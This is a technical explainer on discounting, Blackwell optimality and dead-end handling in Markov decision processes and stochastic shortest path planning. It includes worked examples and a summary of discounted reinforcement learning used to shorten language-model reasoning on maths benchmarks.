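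Mu and colleagues describe why a person might refuse a lottery over waiting times in one case and accept it in another, whereas a discounting agent takes the lottery in both. The person might prefer a certain payment in one day to a 99% chance of payment now and a 1% chance of waiting 100 days, because the long wait would be so unpleasant. But if the certain wait were 99 days, the same person might prefer a 1% chance of payment now and a 99% chance of waiting 100 days, because the lottery offers some hope of avoiding the wait.

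Mu and colleagues also show that an agent can be impatient and still dislike uncertain dates. One of their alternatives values a fixed prize at 1/E[γ^(−τ)]. When the arrival time τ is certain, this equals γ^τ, so the agent is as impatient as before. But at γ = 0.9, the even chance of step 1 or step 19 is worth 0.235, less than the 0.349 for a certain arrival at step 10. Their theorem covers only arrival times with a finite upper limit, which excludes dead ends. If we still apply the formula to dead ends, any chance of never arriving makes the average of γ^(−τ) infinite and the value 0. The agent would then reject even the smallest risk of a dead end, as an agent with an undiscounted step cost would.

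The discount factor normally affects both how impatient an agent is and which risks it takes, but a designer can separate the two. In a grid world that Moghimi and colleagues describe, an agent can choose among six cells with different rewards. One takes four moves to reach and gives a reward of 70 or nothing with equal probability. Another takes eight moves and gives 20 for certain. At γ = 0.8, an agent that maximizes its average return does best by choosing the even chance of 70, which has an average return of 17.9, compared with 4.2 for the certain 20. With the same discount factor and a strong enough penalty for variable returns, the certain 20 becomes the best of the six options.

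### Plans that reverse

With exponential discounting, the kind used so far, an agent that plans to take the safe route still prefers it at the fork. Other kinds of discounting can reverse that preference even if the agent learns nothing new. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the economist Strotz first showed that such discounting can make a plan that is optimal today suboptimal tomorrow.

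The standard example is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + κt), where κ is a positive constant. As Moghimi and colleagues explain, an extra step of delay then matters less when the reward is further away. With κ = 1, waiting one step instead of none halves a reward's value, but waiting ten steps instead of nine reduces it by one eleventh.

Suppose a corridor leads to the fork in the two-route example, and the agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.1. From T steps before the fork, the gamble route is worth 0.9/(1 + 0.1(T + 2)) and the safe route 1/(1 + 0.1(T + 10)).

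| Steps before the fork | Gamble route | Safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| 60 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

At 100 steps from the fork, the agent plans to take the safe route. Within 60 steps, it prefers the gamble, and it takes the gamble at the fork if it still measures delays from the present when it gets there. An agent with exponential discounting would prefer the same route throughout, because the steps along the corridor discount the values of both routes by the same factor.

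Some other discount functions don't produce this reversal either. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist Laibson introduced as an approximation to hyperbolic discounting, multiplies a reward t steps away by βδᵗ if t is at least 1 and leaves an immediate reward unchanged. Both routes give the reward at least two steps after the fork, so the factor β applies to both and cancels. The agent's preference would change only if one route gave it immediately.

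The hyperbolic agent's reversal also depends on the point from which it measures delays. If it always measures them from the start of the corridor, the weights on the rewards at steps 102 and 110 never change, and it still takes the safe route at the fork. But an agent that began at the fork would gamble, so the best action in the same state depends on how much time has passed.

*Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) explains the difference by treating exponential discounting as discounting that is both time-homogeneous and multiplicative. Time homogeneity means that the discount depends only on the length of the delay. Multiplicativity means that the discount over two successive delays is the product of their separate discounts. A hyperbolic agent that always measures delay from the present has time-homogeneous discounting, but its plans can reverse because the discounting is not multiplicative.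 If the agent always measures from the start instead, its discounting is multiplicative but no longer time-homogeneous, so it can keep to its plan but needs a policy that depends on the time.

Moghimi and colleagues argue that an earlier method for hyperbolic discounting, by Fedus and colleagues (2019), overlooked this need for a time-dependent policy. Their own method uses such a policy and outperformed the earlier method in their experiments, which included Atari games.

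Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, demonstrated a reversal in a simulated agent. The agent, AIμ, is related to the theoretical agent AIXI but knows its true environment. It planned approximately, by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take an immediate reward of 4 or continue towards a reward of 1,000, which required six consecutive moves.

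With exponential discounting, the agent never departed from its previous plan. It took the small reward at every step when γ was 0.4 or less and collected the large one repeatedly when γ was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it alternated between the two, probably because their values were too close for the approximate planner to tell apart. Lamont and colleagues also tried a discount function that depends on the time since the start, t^(−1.01). That agent took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually shifted to the large one, and again they detected no departures from its previous plan.

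One of the 11 hyperbolic discounting settings tested produced reversals. In that setting, the agent planned at each of the 200 steps to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one, so it never went for the large one. The large reward remained available throughout because the task was deterministic and had no dead end. In the two-route example, though, an agent that changes its plan at the fork can't change it back, and it has a one in ten chance of losing the target permanently.

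## Discount factors close to one: success first, speed second

When γ is close enough to 1, the more reliable of any two routes is better. If the problem has finitely many states and actions, a single threshold below 1 works for every pair of policies. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. David Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) treated the undiscounted problem as the limit of discounted ones. In the two-route example, the safe route is Blackwell optimal because it is better at every γ above 0.987.

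### Why the optimal policy stops changing

According to Sladký's *On the Set of Optimal Controls for Markov Chains with Rewards*, Blackwell proved that such a policy exists but did not show how to construct it. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a textbook version of the proof. If a policy always chooses the same action in the same state, its Bellman equations are linear, so its value in each state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. The difference between two such policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless the values are always equal, they are equal at only finitely many discount factors. A finite problem has finitely many of these policies and therefore finitely many points where their values cross. Above the highest crossing point, the ranking of the policies doesn't change, so an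 optimal policy stays optimal.

For the two-route example under an arrival reward, the difference is 0.9γ² − γ¹⁰, or γ²(0.9 − γ⁸). For discount factors below 1, this is zero only at γ = 0 and γ ≈ 0.987.

The discount factors from 0 to 1 therefore divide into finitely many segments, with one policy optimal throughout each, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) points out. The two-route example has two segments, but in other cases a policy can stop being optimal as γ rises and later become optimal again. Suppose one route takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Another arrives in 1 step with probability 0.3, in 19 steps with probability 0.65, and otherwise leads to a dead end. The second route is better below γ = 0.937, the first is better from there to 0.979, and the second is better again above that. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.96 would make the agent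 switch from the second route, which succeeds with probability 0.95, to the first, which succeeds with probability 0.9.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show that such reversals can occur at any chosen list of discount factors, even with only two policies. They also define the Blackwell discount factor, the lowest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell optimal ones. It can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards. Another gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 after two, for a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.75 and less at every other discount factor. Both actions are optimal at 0.75, so an agent trained there could learn the second, and the Blackwell discount factor is 0.75.

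The argument requires a finite problem. Suppose the agent could choose a route of any length k ≥ 2 steps, and that a route of k steps succeeded with probability 1 − 1/k. The best route would take about 10 steps at γ = 0.99, 32 at γ = 0.999 and 100 at γ = 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, the best route keeps getting longer and more reliable, so no route is Blackwell optimal.

### How close to 1 the threshold can be

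No single discount factor is high enough for every finite problem. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early version of their paper on power-seeking, gives a small example. An agent can collect a reward x on one step or a reward of 1 on the next, and it prefers to wait only if γ is above x. For any γ below 1, some x lies between γ and 1, and the agent then prefers not to wait. For a given γ close to 1, though, the optimal policies for most reward functions in such an environment no longer change as γ rises further towards 1.

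A designer who knows the size of the problem can calculate a γ that is certainly high enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive one from the number of states, the largest reward and the common denominator of the transition probabilities. Their method uses the fact that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve the result, partly by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. With n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W, and probabilities that are multiples of 1/M, the threshold is roughly no closer to 1 than

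1 / (4 × W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × B),

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1.

With an occupancy reward, the two-route example has 13 states, W = 1 and M = 10. The earlier bound guarantees only that the gap between the threshold and 1 is more than about 10⁻⁹²⁷, and the newer bound raises this to 7 × 10⁻¹⁷. The true gap is 0.013. Both bounds must hold for the worst problem of that size, and the two-route example is much easier.

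The hard cases are problems where success is extremely rare. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one in which an agent can either wait or try to reach a state that gives a positive reward on every later step. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and each attempt gives a negative reward. An attempt has several stages, each with a 1/M chance of success, and a failure at any stage sends the agent back to the start. Suppose an attempt gives a reward of −1, the final state gives 1 per step, M is 10, and there are four stages. The agent then needs 10,000 attempts on average, so trying is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.9999. With eight stages, γ has to be above about 0.99999999. At any lower discount factor, the agent's best policy is never to try, even though repeated attempts would eventually succeed with probability 1.

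This example depends on what the agent loses by making an attempt. If the target carries the only reward and every action's result is certain, the shortest route is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1, so there is no trade-off between success and speed. Allamigeon and colleagues find deterministic problems with thresholds very close to 1, but these have rewards on many states.

### The order of comparison

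Blackwell optimality has a simple meaning when the only reward is for reaching a target. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from an approximation. When 1 − γ is small, γ^τ is close to 1 − (1 − γ)τ. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its successful runs take L steps on average, its value is therefore roughly

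V ≈ p × (1 − (1 − γ)L).

Ayoub and colleagues write L − 1 instead of L because they don't discount the first step. If no run lasts longer than H steps, the error in the version with L is at most (1 − γ)² × H(H − 1)/2. For the two-route example, the approximation gives:

| Discount factor | Gamble route, exact | Gamble route, approximate | Safe route, exact | Safe route, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
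| 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.599 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 0.999 | 0.898 | 0.898 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The approximate values of the two routes are equal when 0.9 × (1 − 2(1 − γ)) = 1 − 10(1 − γ), which gives γ = 0.988. The exact threshold is 0.987. At γ = 0.95, the approximation is poor for the safe route because discounting over ten steps is too far from linear.

For two policies with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and mean lengths L₁ and L₂, the difference in value is roughly

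(p₁ − p₂) − (1 − γ)(p₁L₁ − p₂L₂).

As γ approaches 1, the second term shrinks to zero and the first doesn't change, so any difference in success probability, however small, eventually outweighs any fixed difference in length. If the success probabilities are equal, the first term is zero and the policy with the shorter successful runs is better. Every Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest available success probability and, among policies with that probability, the smallest L, as Ayoub and colleagues prove. Some planning criteria impose this order by definition, without a discount factor.

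A policy can have the best p and the smallest L and still not be Blackwell optimal. For example, a policy that arrives at step 1 or step 19 with equal probability has the same mean arrival time as one that always arrives at step 10, but it has a higher value at every γ below 1. A corollary in the paper's appendix treats having the best p and smallest L as equivalent to Blackwell optimality, which is too strong when the only available policies are ones like these two.

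Ayoub and colleagues suggest that adding a small penalty per step to the reward for success gives the same ordering. The penalty does put success first, but it can break ties differently when failure ends the run. Between two policies that each succeed 90% of the time, it can favour the one that fails faster, even if its successful runs take slightly longer.

### Language models that reason in fewer steps

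Ayoub and colleagues tested this on language models that solve mathematics problems. Such a model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and then gives an answer, which a program checks. Each token is a step, a correct answer is the target, and a wrong answer is a dead end because the model can't try again. They reward the model with

γᴷ × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + a reward for correct formatting,

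where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They leave the tokens of the final answer undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by about 0.5% to 1%, because the models sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large changes between updates, since a model under pressure to be brief can learn to stop early and lose the ability to reason.

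Ayoub and colleagues used GRPO to train four models, each with and without discounting. They tested the two smaller models on GSM8K and the harder MATH, and averaged the results over three training runs with ten evaluations each. They trained the two larger models on part of the DeepScaleR collection and averaged the results over five evaluations on four other tests. Accuracy is the percentage of problems that a model solves with its first answer.

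| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, undiscounted | Mean tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
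| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose in most rows. The accuracy result is partly due to how Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor. They tried several values, kept those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting, and reported the one with the shortest responses. The test scores are still informative because this selection used only training accuracy. They show that some discount factor below 1 shortened responses with little or no loss of accuracy, but not that a value picked in advance would have done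 so.

The theory does not predict the large gains on AMC 2023. At γ = 1 the reward for correctness is accuracy, so no discounted policy can be more accurate on the training problems than the undiscounted optimum. If the gains are more than noise, either the undiscounted training stopped short of its optimum or shorter reasoning generalizes better to new problems. Ayoub and colleagues leave the second possibility for future work.

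They also varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower discount factors reliably shortened its responses, but accuracy fell when γ was too low. A value that is harmless over ten steps can be far too low over several hundred. If every response became 48 tokens shorter, the average reduction for Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the threshold formula implies that the saving would outweigh a relative loss of accuracy of up to 4.7% at γ = 0.999 and about 0.5% at γ = 0.9999.

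The general bounds don't help choose γ here. Every possible sequence of tokens is a separate state, so the number of states is enormous and the γ that the bounds guarantee will work is practically 1. Ayoub and colleagues suggest adjusting γ until training accuracy matches that of the undiscounted run or begins to dip below it.

Their theorem also doesn't imply that a model can always shorten its reasoning without losing accuracy, because it compares lengths only among the most accurate policies available. If the highest accuracy requires long responses, a γ close enough to 1 keeps them long.

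### Exactly one

Since success matters more as γ rises, a designer might set γ to exactly 1. Under an arrival reward, a policy's value is then the probability that it ever reaches the target. Speed no longer matters when choosing between policies with the same probability, so an agent that can wait may never set out.

In the building with four rooms, the agent can stay in the hall, enter the cellar, or walk to the gallery and push at the library door until it opens. At γ = 1, being in the hall is worth 1, because an agent there can still reach the library with certainty. Walking to the gallery and staying in the hall for one more step are also worth 1, because both keep the library just as reachable. Only entering the cellar is worth less. An agent that always picks an action with the highest value will therefore never enter the cellar, but it may choose to stay in the hall at every step.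 If it does, the library remains reachable forever, but the agent's probability of reaching it is 0.

Each choice to wait is harmless if the agent leaves later. Waiting is worth 1 only if it does leave, and comparing the values of actions doesn't make it leave. With any γ below 1, waiting one step multiplies the value by γ. At γ = 0.9, walking to the gallery is worth 0.74 and waiting one step first is worth 0.66, so the agent leaves immediately.

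A related problem is that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution when γ is below 1 but can have many when γ = 1. For example, at γ = 1 an agent could value both the hall and the gallery at 5, although the library's reward is only 1. The hall would be worth 5 because the agent can stay there, and the gallery would be worth 5 because the agent can return to the hall. Any shared value of 1 or more also satisfies the equations, so an algorithm that starts with estimates that are too high may never correct them. When γ is below 1, each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property called contraction. Allamigeon and colleagues cite the possible failure of contraction at γ = 1 as one reason why Blackwell optimal policies are harder to compute than discounted ones.

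Under an occupancy reward the undiscounted total is infinite, so researchers usually use the average reward per step over an endless run instead. The safe route then has an average of 1 and the gamble an average of 0.9. As Grand-Clément and Petrik note, nothing that happens in a finite period affects this average. An agent that waits in the hall for a million steps before going to the library and staying there also has an average of 1. So a policy can have the best possible average, as every Blackwell optimal policy does, without being Blackwell optimal.

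The approximation for V shows what the average leaves out. Dividing it by 1 − γ gives the value under an occupancy reward:

V ≈ p/(1 − γ) − pL.

The average reward captures only the first term, which depends on the success probability. A stricter criterion, bias optimality, also compares the second term and so takes speed into account. Allamigeon and colleagues study a series of such criteria, each breaking ties left by the one before. A policy that satisfies all of them is Blackwell optimal.

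A fixed deadline also stops the agent from waiting forever, if its policy can depend on the time left. With 100 steps available and γ = 1, an agent at the fork in the two-route example could wait for up to 90 steps without lowering its expected return. It would then have to take the safe route, because waiting longer would leave too little time to complete it. Ayoub and colleagues assume such a deadline and prove that a Blackwell optimal policy is then also optimal at γ = 1. The reverse doesn't hold, since a policy that waits for 90 steps is optimal at γ = 1 but not at any lower discount factor.

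A γ just below 1 breaks the tie, but only by a small margin. At γ = 0.999, walking to the gallery is worth 0.997 and waiting one step first is worth 0.996. An agent that learns these values from experience has to estimate them to within about 0.001 to know that it should leave. At γ = 0.9, the gap is about 0.07. Raising γ makes the agent more careful about dead ends, but also makes it harder for the agent to learn that it should go to the target at all.

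## Setting the price of failure directly: penalties, priorities and thresholds

A discount factor determines both how strongly the agent prefers to reach the target sooner and how heavily it penalizes a dead end. Planning researchers often leave out discounting and set the penalty for failure separately. In their standard model, the stochastic shortest path problem, actions have costs, and the best policy minimizes the expected total cost of reaching the target.

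An infinite penalty for failure works if some policy is certain to reach the target. But as with the undiscounted step cost, any chance of failure makes a policy's expected cost infinite, so if every policy might fail, the planner has no basis for choosing between them. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death. If the cost of death is infinite, so is the expected cost of every plan.

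### A finite penalty

The simplest solution is to charge the agent a fixed penalty D for entering a dead end and then stop the run. If a policy costs c on average before any penalty and reaches the target with probability p, then

expected cost = c + (1 − p) × D.

A more reliable policy beats one with lower step penalties once D exceeds the difference in step penalties divided by the gain in success probability. In the two-route example, with a penalty of 1 per step, the safe route incurs 8 more in step penalties and succeeds 10 percentage points more often, so D has to be above 80.

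It can be hard to guess how large D needs to be. Suppose a factory has two ways to complete an order, one with an expected cost of 475 + 0.05D and the other with an expected cost of 90 + 0.1D. The first fails half as often but costs 385 more before the penalty, so it is better only if D is above 385/0.05 = 7,700. If D is 5,000, which is more than ten times the first option's cost before the penalty, the second option still has the lower expected cost, at 590 against 725.

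Kolobov and colleagues point out that a dead-end penalty of D can also leave the agent better off in a dead end than in a state where it could still succeed. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1), reaches the target with probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is D + ε, which is more than the dead end's cost of D. They say that raising D doesn't help, but this is because the action's cost in their example rises with D. If the action has a fixed cost c, the problem disappears once D is above c/ε.

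Their solution is to let the agent pay D and give up in any state, so no state costs more than D:

J(s) = min{ D, the lowest value over all actions of [cost of the action + average J of the next state] }.

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s. Giving up works like an extra action that costs D and always ends the task, so standard algorithms can solve the problem. D is then the most the agent will pay to reach the target. The two-route example has three possible outcomes, depending on D:

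| D | Gamble route | Safe route | Giving up | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 10 | 2 | Give up |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | Gamble |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 80 | Either route |
| 500 | 52 | 10 | 500 | Safe |

When D is below about 2.2, the agent gives up immediately, even though it could reach the target with certainty.

A penalty also doesn't set a minimum success probability. In another example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and succeeds half of the time, while another costs 3 and always succeeds. If the penalty for failure is D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a planner could return either.

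A penalty can even favour a route that is both less reliable and slower. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, compare a safe route that always succeeds at a cost of 20 with a risky one that succeeds 40% of the time. The risky route costs 25 when it succeeds. When it fails, it does so on the first action, after the agent has spent only 5. With D = 10, its expected cost is

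0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

The agent therefore takes the risky route, because the penalty is small enough that early failures lower the average. Here, any D above about 11.7 would make the safe route better.

Requiring a minimum success probability doesn't remove this bias. If the requirement is 40%, the risky route meets it and still has the lower expected cost. Hong and colleagues (2021) proposed a "chance-constrained" method that limits the probability of failure and stops counting costs when a run fails. With no penalty for failing, the risky route's expected cost falls to 13.

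For any finite problem, though, Kolobov and colleagues prove that there is some penalty D above which the best policies have the highest possible success probability. They know of no principled way to find such a D in advance, but say it is usually easy to guess. D = 500 gave policies with the highest success probability on all 21 of the planning-competition benchmark problems they tried. This was also at least ten times faster than their separate method for an infinite penalty. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Pereira and de Barros, 2026) uses a finite penalty in a learning algorithm.

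### Success first, cost second

If failure carries an infinite penalty, a planner can first find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the target, then choose the one among them whose successful runs have the lowest average cost. A Blackwell optimal policy follows the same order when the target carries the only reward, but here the designer imposes that order directly, without a discount factor.

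Kolobov and colleagues turn the second stage into an ordinary shortest path problem. Let P*(s) be the highest success probability from state s. They keep only the actions that achieve it, and replace the probability of each transition from s to s′ with

(original probability of s′) × P*(s′) / P*(s).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of the transition given that the run eventually succeeds. Dead ends have P* = 0, so the new problem excludes them, and its expected costs are averages over successful runs only.

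*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposes the same order of comparison and shows how it can differ from minimising total cost. In its example, two actions each lead to success with probability 0.95. A third gives the agent 1 unit immediately but leads to success with probability only 0.05. Dead ends add no cost, so the expected total costs are 1.1, 2.1 and −0.9, and the third action has the lowest. Comparing success probability first rules out the third action, and comparing cost next selects the lower-cost action of the other two. Its average cost over successful runs is 1/0.95, about 1.05.

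In his example, the agent could also wait at the start forever, like the undiscounted agent in the hall. He requires every action outside the target to have a positive cost, so the second stage rules this out.

The weakness of this order is that no saving in cost can justify any loss of reliability. In the factory example, the agent would choose the more reliable option even if it cost a billion.

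In *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, Trevizan and Teichteil-Königsbuch (2017) still maximize the probability of success first but change the second stage. Their Min-Cost given Max-Prob criterion averages the cost over all runs, including what the agent spends before entering a dead end. Suppose two routes each succeed 90% of the time. The first takes 12 steps when it succeeds and 1 step when it fails, while the second takes 10 steps when it succeeds and 40 when it fails. The first route is better under this criterion because it averages 10.9 steps over all runs, against 13 for the second, even though the second is shorter over successful runs.

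Which average is appropriate depends on what the cost represents. Roche and colleagues give the example of drones sent to fight a wildfire. If the cost is time, the ten seconds a drone flies before crashing don't matter, because the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly. But the operator pays for fuel whether or not a drone arrives, so the average over all runs better measures the fuel bill. Counting all runs favours early failures over late ones, but only between policies with the same success probability.

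### Trading cost against success

Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, propose a criterion that allows an agent to give up some reliability for a large enough saving. GUBS stands for "Goals with Utility-Based Semantics". The agent maximises

E[u(C)] + K × P(the agent reaches the target),

where C is the total cost of a run, u is a utility that falls as the cost rises, and K is a bonus for success. A run that never arrives has an infinite cost and gets the lowest utility, which we can set to 0.

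If u(C) = γ^C, each step adds 1 to C, and K = 0, this is the discounted arrival reward. A positive K makes the agent more cautious without changing γ. At γ = 0.95, the gamble route is worth 0.812 + 0.9K and the safe route is worth 0.599 + K, so the safe route is better when K is above about 2.14.

The best action can also depend on the agent's accumulated cost. With K = 1, an agent that starts at the fork gambles, but one that reaches it after 15 steps takes the safe route. The earlier steps have reduced the utility it could gain by arriving sooner, while the bonus for arriving is still 1. The planner therefore has to track past costs as well as the current state. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (Crispino, Freire and Delgado) uses tree search that estimates the value of actions by sampling possible futures.

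A designer who wants a success probability of at least 95% still has to work out which K to use. *Planning with Formal Reachability Guarantees in Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Chanel and Watanabe, 2026) derives a formula for a goal reward large enough to guarantee a required success probability.

For the version of GUBS above, it is easy to derive a bound of this kind. Suppose u lies between 0 and 1, and let P* be the highest success probability available. A policy that succeeds with probability p is worth at most p(1 + K), because its failed runs are worth nothing. The most reliable policy is worth at least P* × K. An optimal policy must be worth at least as much, so its success probability is at least P* × K/(1 + K). To guarantee a success probability of θ, it is therefore enough to set

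K ≥ θ/(P* − θ).

With P* = 1 and θ = 0.95, K = 19 is enough. This is much more than the 2.14 that the two-route example needs at γ = 0.95, because the bound has to hold for every problem with the same P*. The bound also grows without limit as θ approaches P*, and the designer has to know P* to calculate it.

Roche, Chanel and Watanabe tested their method on aircraft routing and on Exploding Blocksworld, a planning benchmark. They report much lower expected costs than with i-dual, which in practice puts success first. They also report that their method avoids chance-constrained planning's bias towards low-cost failures. They describe it as a tractable approximation to a different problem, in which the designer sets the minimum success probability and the planner minimises the cost of successful runs.

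### A required success probability

In their paper on conditional cost, Roche and colleagues address that problem directly:

minimise E[C | the agent reaches the target], subject to P(the agent reaches the target) ≥ θ.

If θ is the highest success probability available, this is the same as putting success first. A lower θ allows the agent to take some risk. In the two-route example, the agent gambles if θ is 0.9 or less, for an average cost of 2 over successful runs, and takes the safe route if θ is 1. If θ = 0.95, the best policy is to choose the route by tossing a fair coin. It succeeds 95% of the time, and its successful runs cost (0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 10)/0.95, about 6.2, on average. The 95% guarantee applies before the toss, and if the toss comes up for the gamble, the chance of success drops to 90%.

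The best policy may have to depend on what the agent has already spent. In an ordinary shortest path problem, past costs add the same amount to every option and don't affect the choice. Here, they count only if the run succeeds. If the agent has spent c so far, its current run contributes

c × (chance of success from here) + (average future cost, counting failed runs as 0)

to the total cost of successful runs. Past spending is multiplied by the chance of success, so it matters when actions differ in that chance.

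Roche and colleagues illustrate this with a state where the agent has two actions. A slow attempt costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent can try again if it fails. A quick attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6, but failure leads to a dead end. Suppose the agent needs a success probability of 0.64. It can make one slow attempt and, if that fails, one quick one. This succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, at an average cost of 5.84 over successful runs. A policy that ignores past costs must use the same probabilities for the two actions every time. To succeed 64% of the time, it must choose the slow attempt with probability 0.526, and its successful runs then cost 6.13 on average.

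To find the best policy, Roche and colleagues include the amount spent so far in the state. They assume that costs are positive whole numbers and that the agent has a fixed budget, so the number of states is finite. For a given Λ, the planner scores each successful run C − Λ and each failed run 0, and finds the policy with the lowest average score. It repeats this with different values of Λ until it finds the lowest average cost that meets the required success probability. The result is either a single policy or a pair of policies, one of which the agent picks at random before it starts.

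Under this scoring, a successful run that costs more than Λ gets a positive score, which is worse than the 0 for failing. An agent whose accumulated cost already exceeds Λ therefore does best by deliberately entering a dead end, even if the target is one step away. When the required success probability doesn't affect the choice of policy, Λ is the average cost of successful runs, so a very high-cost success would raise the average, while a failure would leave it unchanged. A stricter requirement raises Λ and makes deliberate failure less likely. Under GUBS, reaching the target is always worth at least K more than failing, whatever cost the agent has accumulated.

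Roche and colleagues compared their planner with two others on 16 problems. In nine of them, a car crosses a triangular grid where any move may cause a flat tyre, and spare tyres are available along a longer route. In the other seven, an agent must cross a river that may carry it over a waterfall. One of the other planners prioritised success. The second used a penalty for dead ends and required the same minimum success probability as the new planner, but minimised the average cost of all runs. For each of 20 required success probabilities, Roche and colleagues ran this second planner with penalties from 1 to 1,000 and kept the policy whose successful runs had the lowest cost.

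| Problems | Average saving, penalty planner | Average saving, new planner | Largest saving, new planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0–7% | 10–23% | 60% |
| River | 0–40% | 23–50% | 61% |

The savings are reductions in the average cost of successful runs, compared with putting success first. Much of each saving comes from accepting more failures, so the savings don't show that the new planner finds lower-cost routes at the same level of safety. The 20 required probabilities were evenly spaced, so the averages include very low probabilities that few operators would accept.

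In one car problem, the new planner and the penalty planner both produced policies that succeeded 2% of the time, but successful runs cost 28.4 on average with the new planner and 39.8 with the penalty planner. How often the car arrived depended more on the size of the penalty, D, than on the required success probability. With D = 100, it always arrived, whatever the requirement, and with D = 50 it arrived about 94% of the time even when the requirement was 15%. Roche and colleagues acknowledge that neither of the other planners minimises the cost of successful runs, so the measure favours their own.

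They also say that, to their knowledge, no existing planner targets this objective. But *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* posed the same problem in 2024 and solved an approximate version of it. The 2026 planner solves it exactly, but only among policies that stay within the budget.

### How discounting compares

Teichteil-Königsbuch argues that discounted cost is the wrong criterion when dead ends are unavoidable, because the cost of failed runs can influence the choice of route. He tests this in a grid where doors may close permanently and leave the agent in a dead end. Each move costs 1 until a door closes, then 2 on the riskier route or 4 on the more reliable one. Even with γ above 0.99, planners that minimised discounted cost didn't find the policy with the highest success probability.

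Raising γ further may not make the agent prefer the more reliable route. Suppose that route fails 10% of the time and the riskier one 15%. If we ignore penalties before failure, the expected discounted penalty is 0.1 × 4/(1 − γ) = 0.4/(1 − γ) for the more reliable route and 0.15 × 2/(1 − γ) = 0.3/(1 − γ) for the riskier one. The riskier route has the lower expected penalty at every γ because the penalty per step in its dead end is half as large.

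In a second version of the grid, the target may disappear when the agent passes through a door, and the two routes are equally reliable. The discounting planners found the highest success probability, but they chose the route with lower costs in failed runs and higher costs in successful ones.

Discounting did much better when all dead ends had the same cost. On a version of the car problem, any γ above 0.95 produced the same policies as putting success first. On Exploding Blocksworld, any γ above 0.3 was enough. Teichteil-Königsbuch's remaining objection is that the designer can't know this minimum in advance, which is also true of the penalty D.

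His objection about unequal dead ends doesn't apply to an arrival reward, which gives 0 to every failed run, however and whenever it fails. An arrival reward also avoids the problem of penalizing failure too lightly. In the counter-example from Roche and colleagues, every action has a penalty of 5, so the safe route takes four steps and the risky one five. The routes' discounted values are γ⁴ and 0.4γ⁵, so the safe route is better at every γ.

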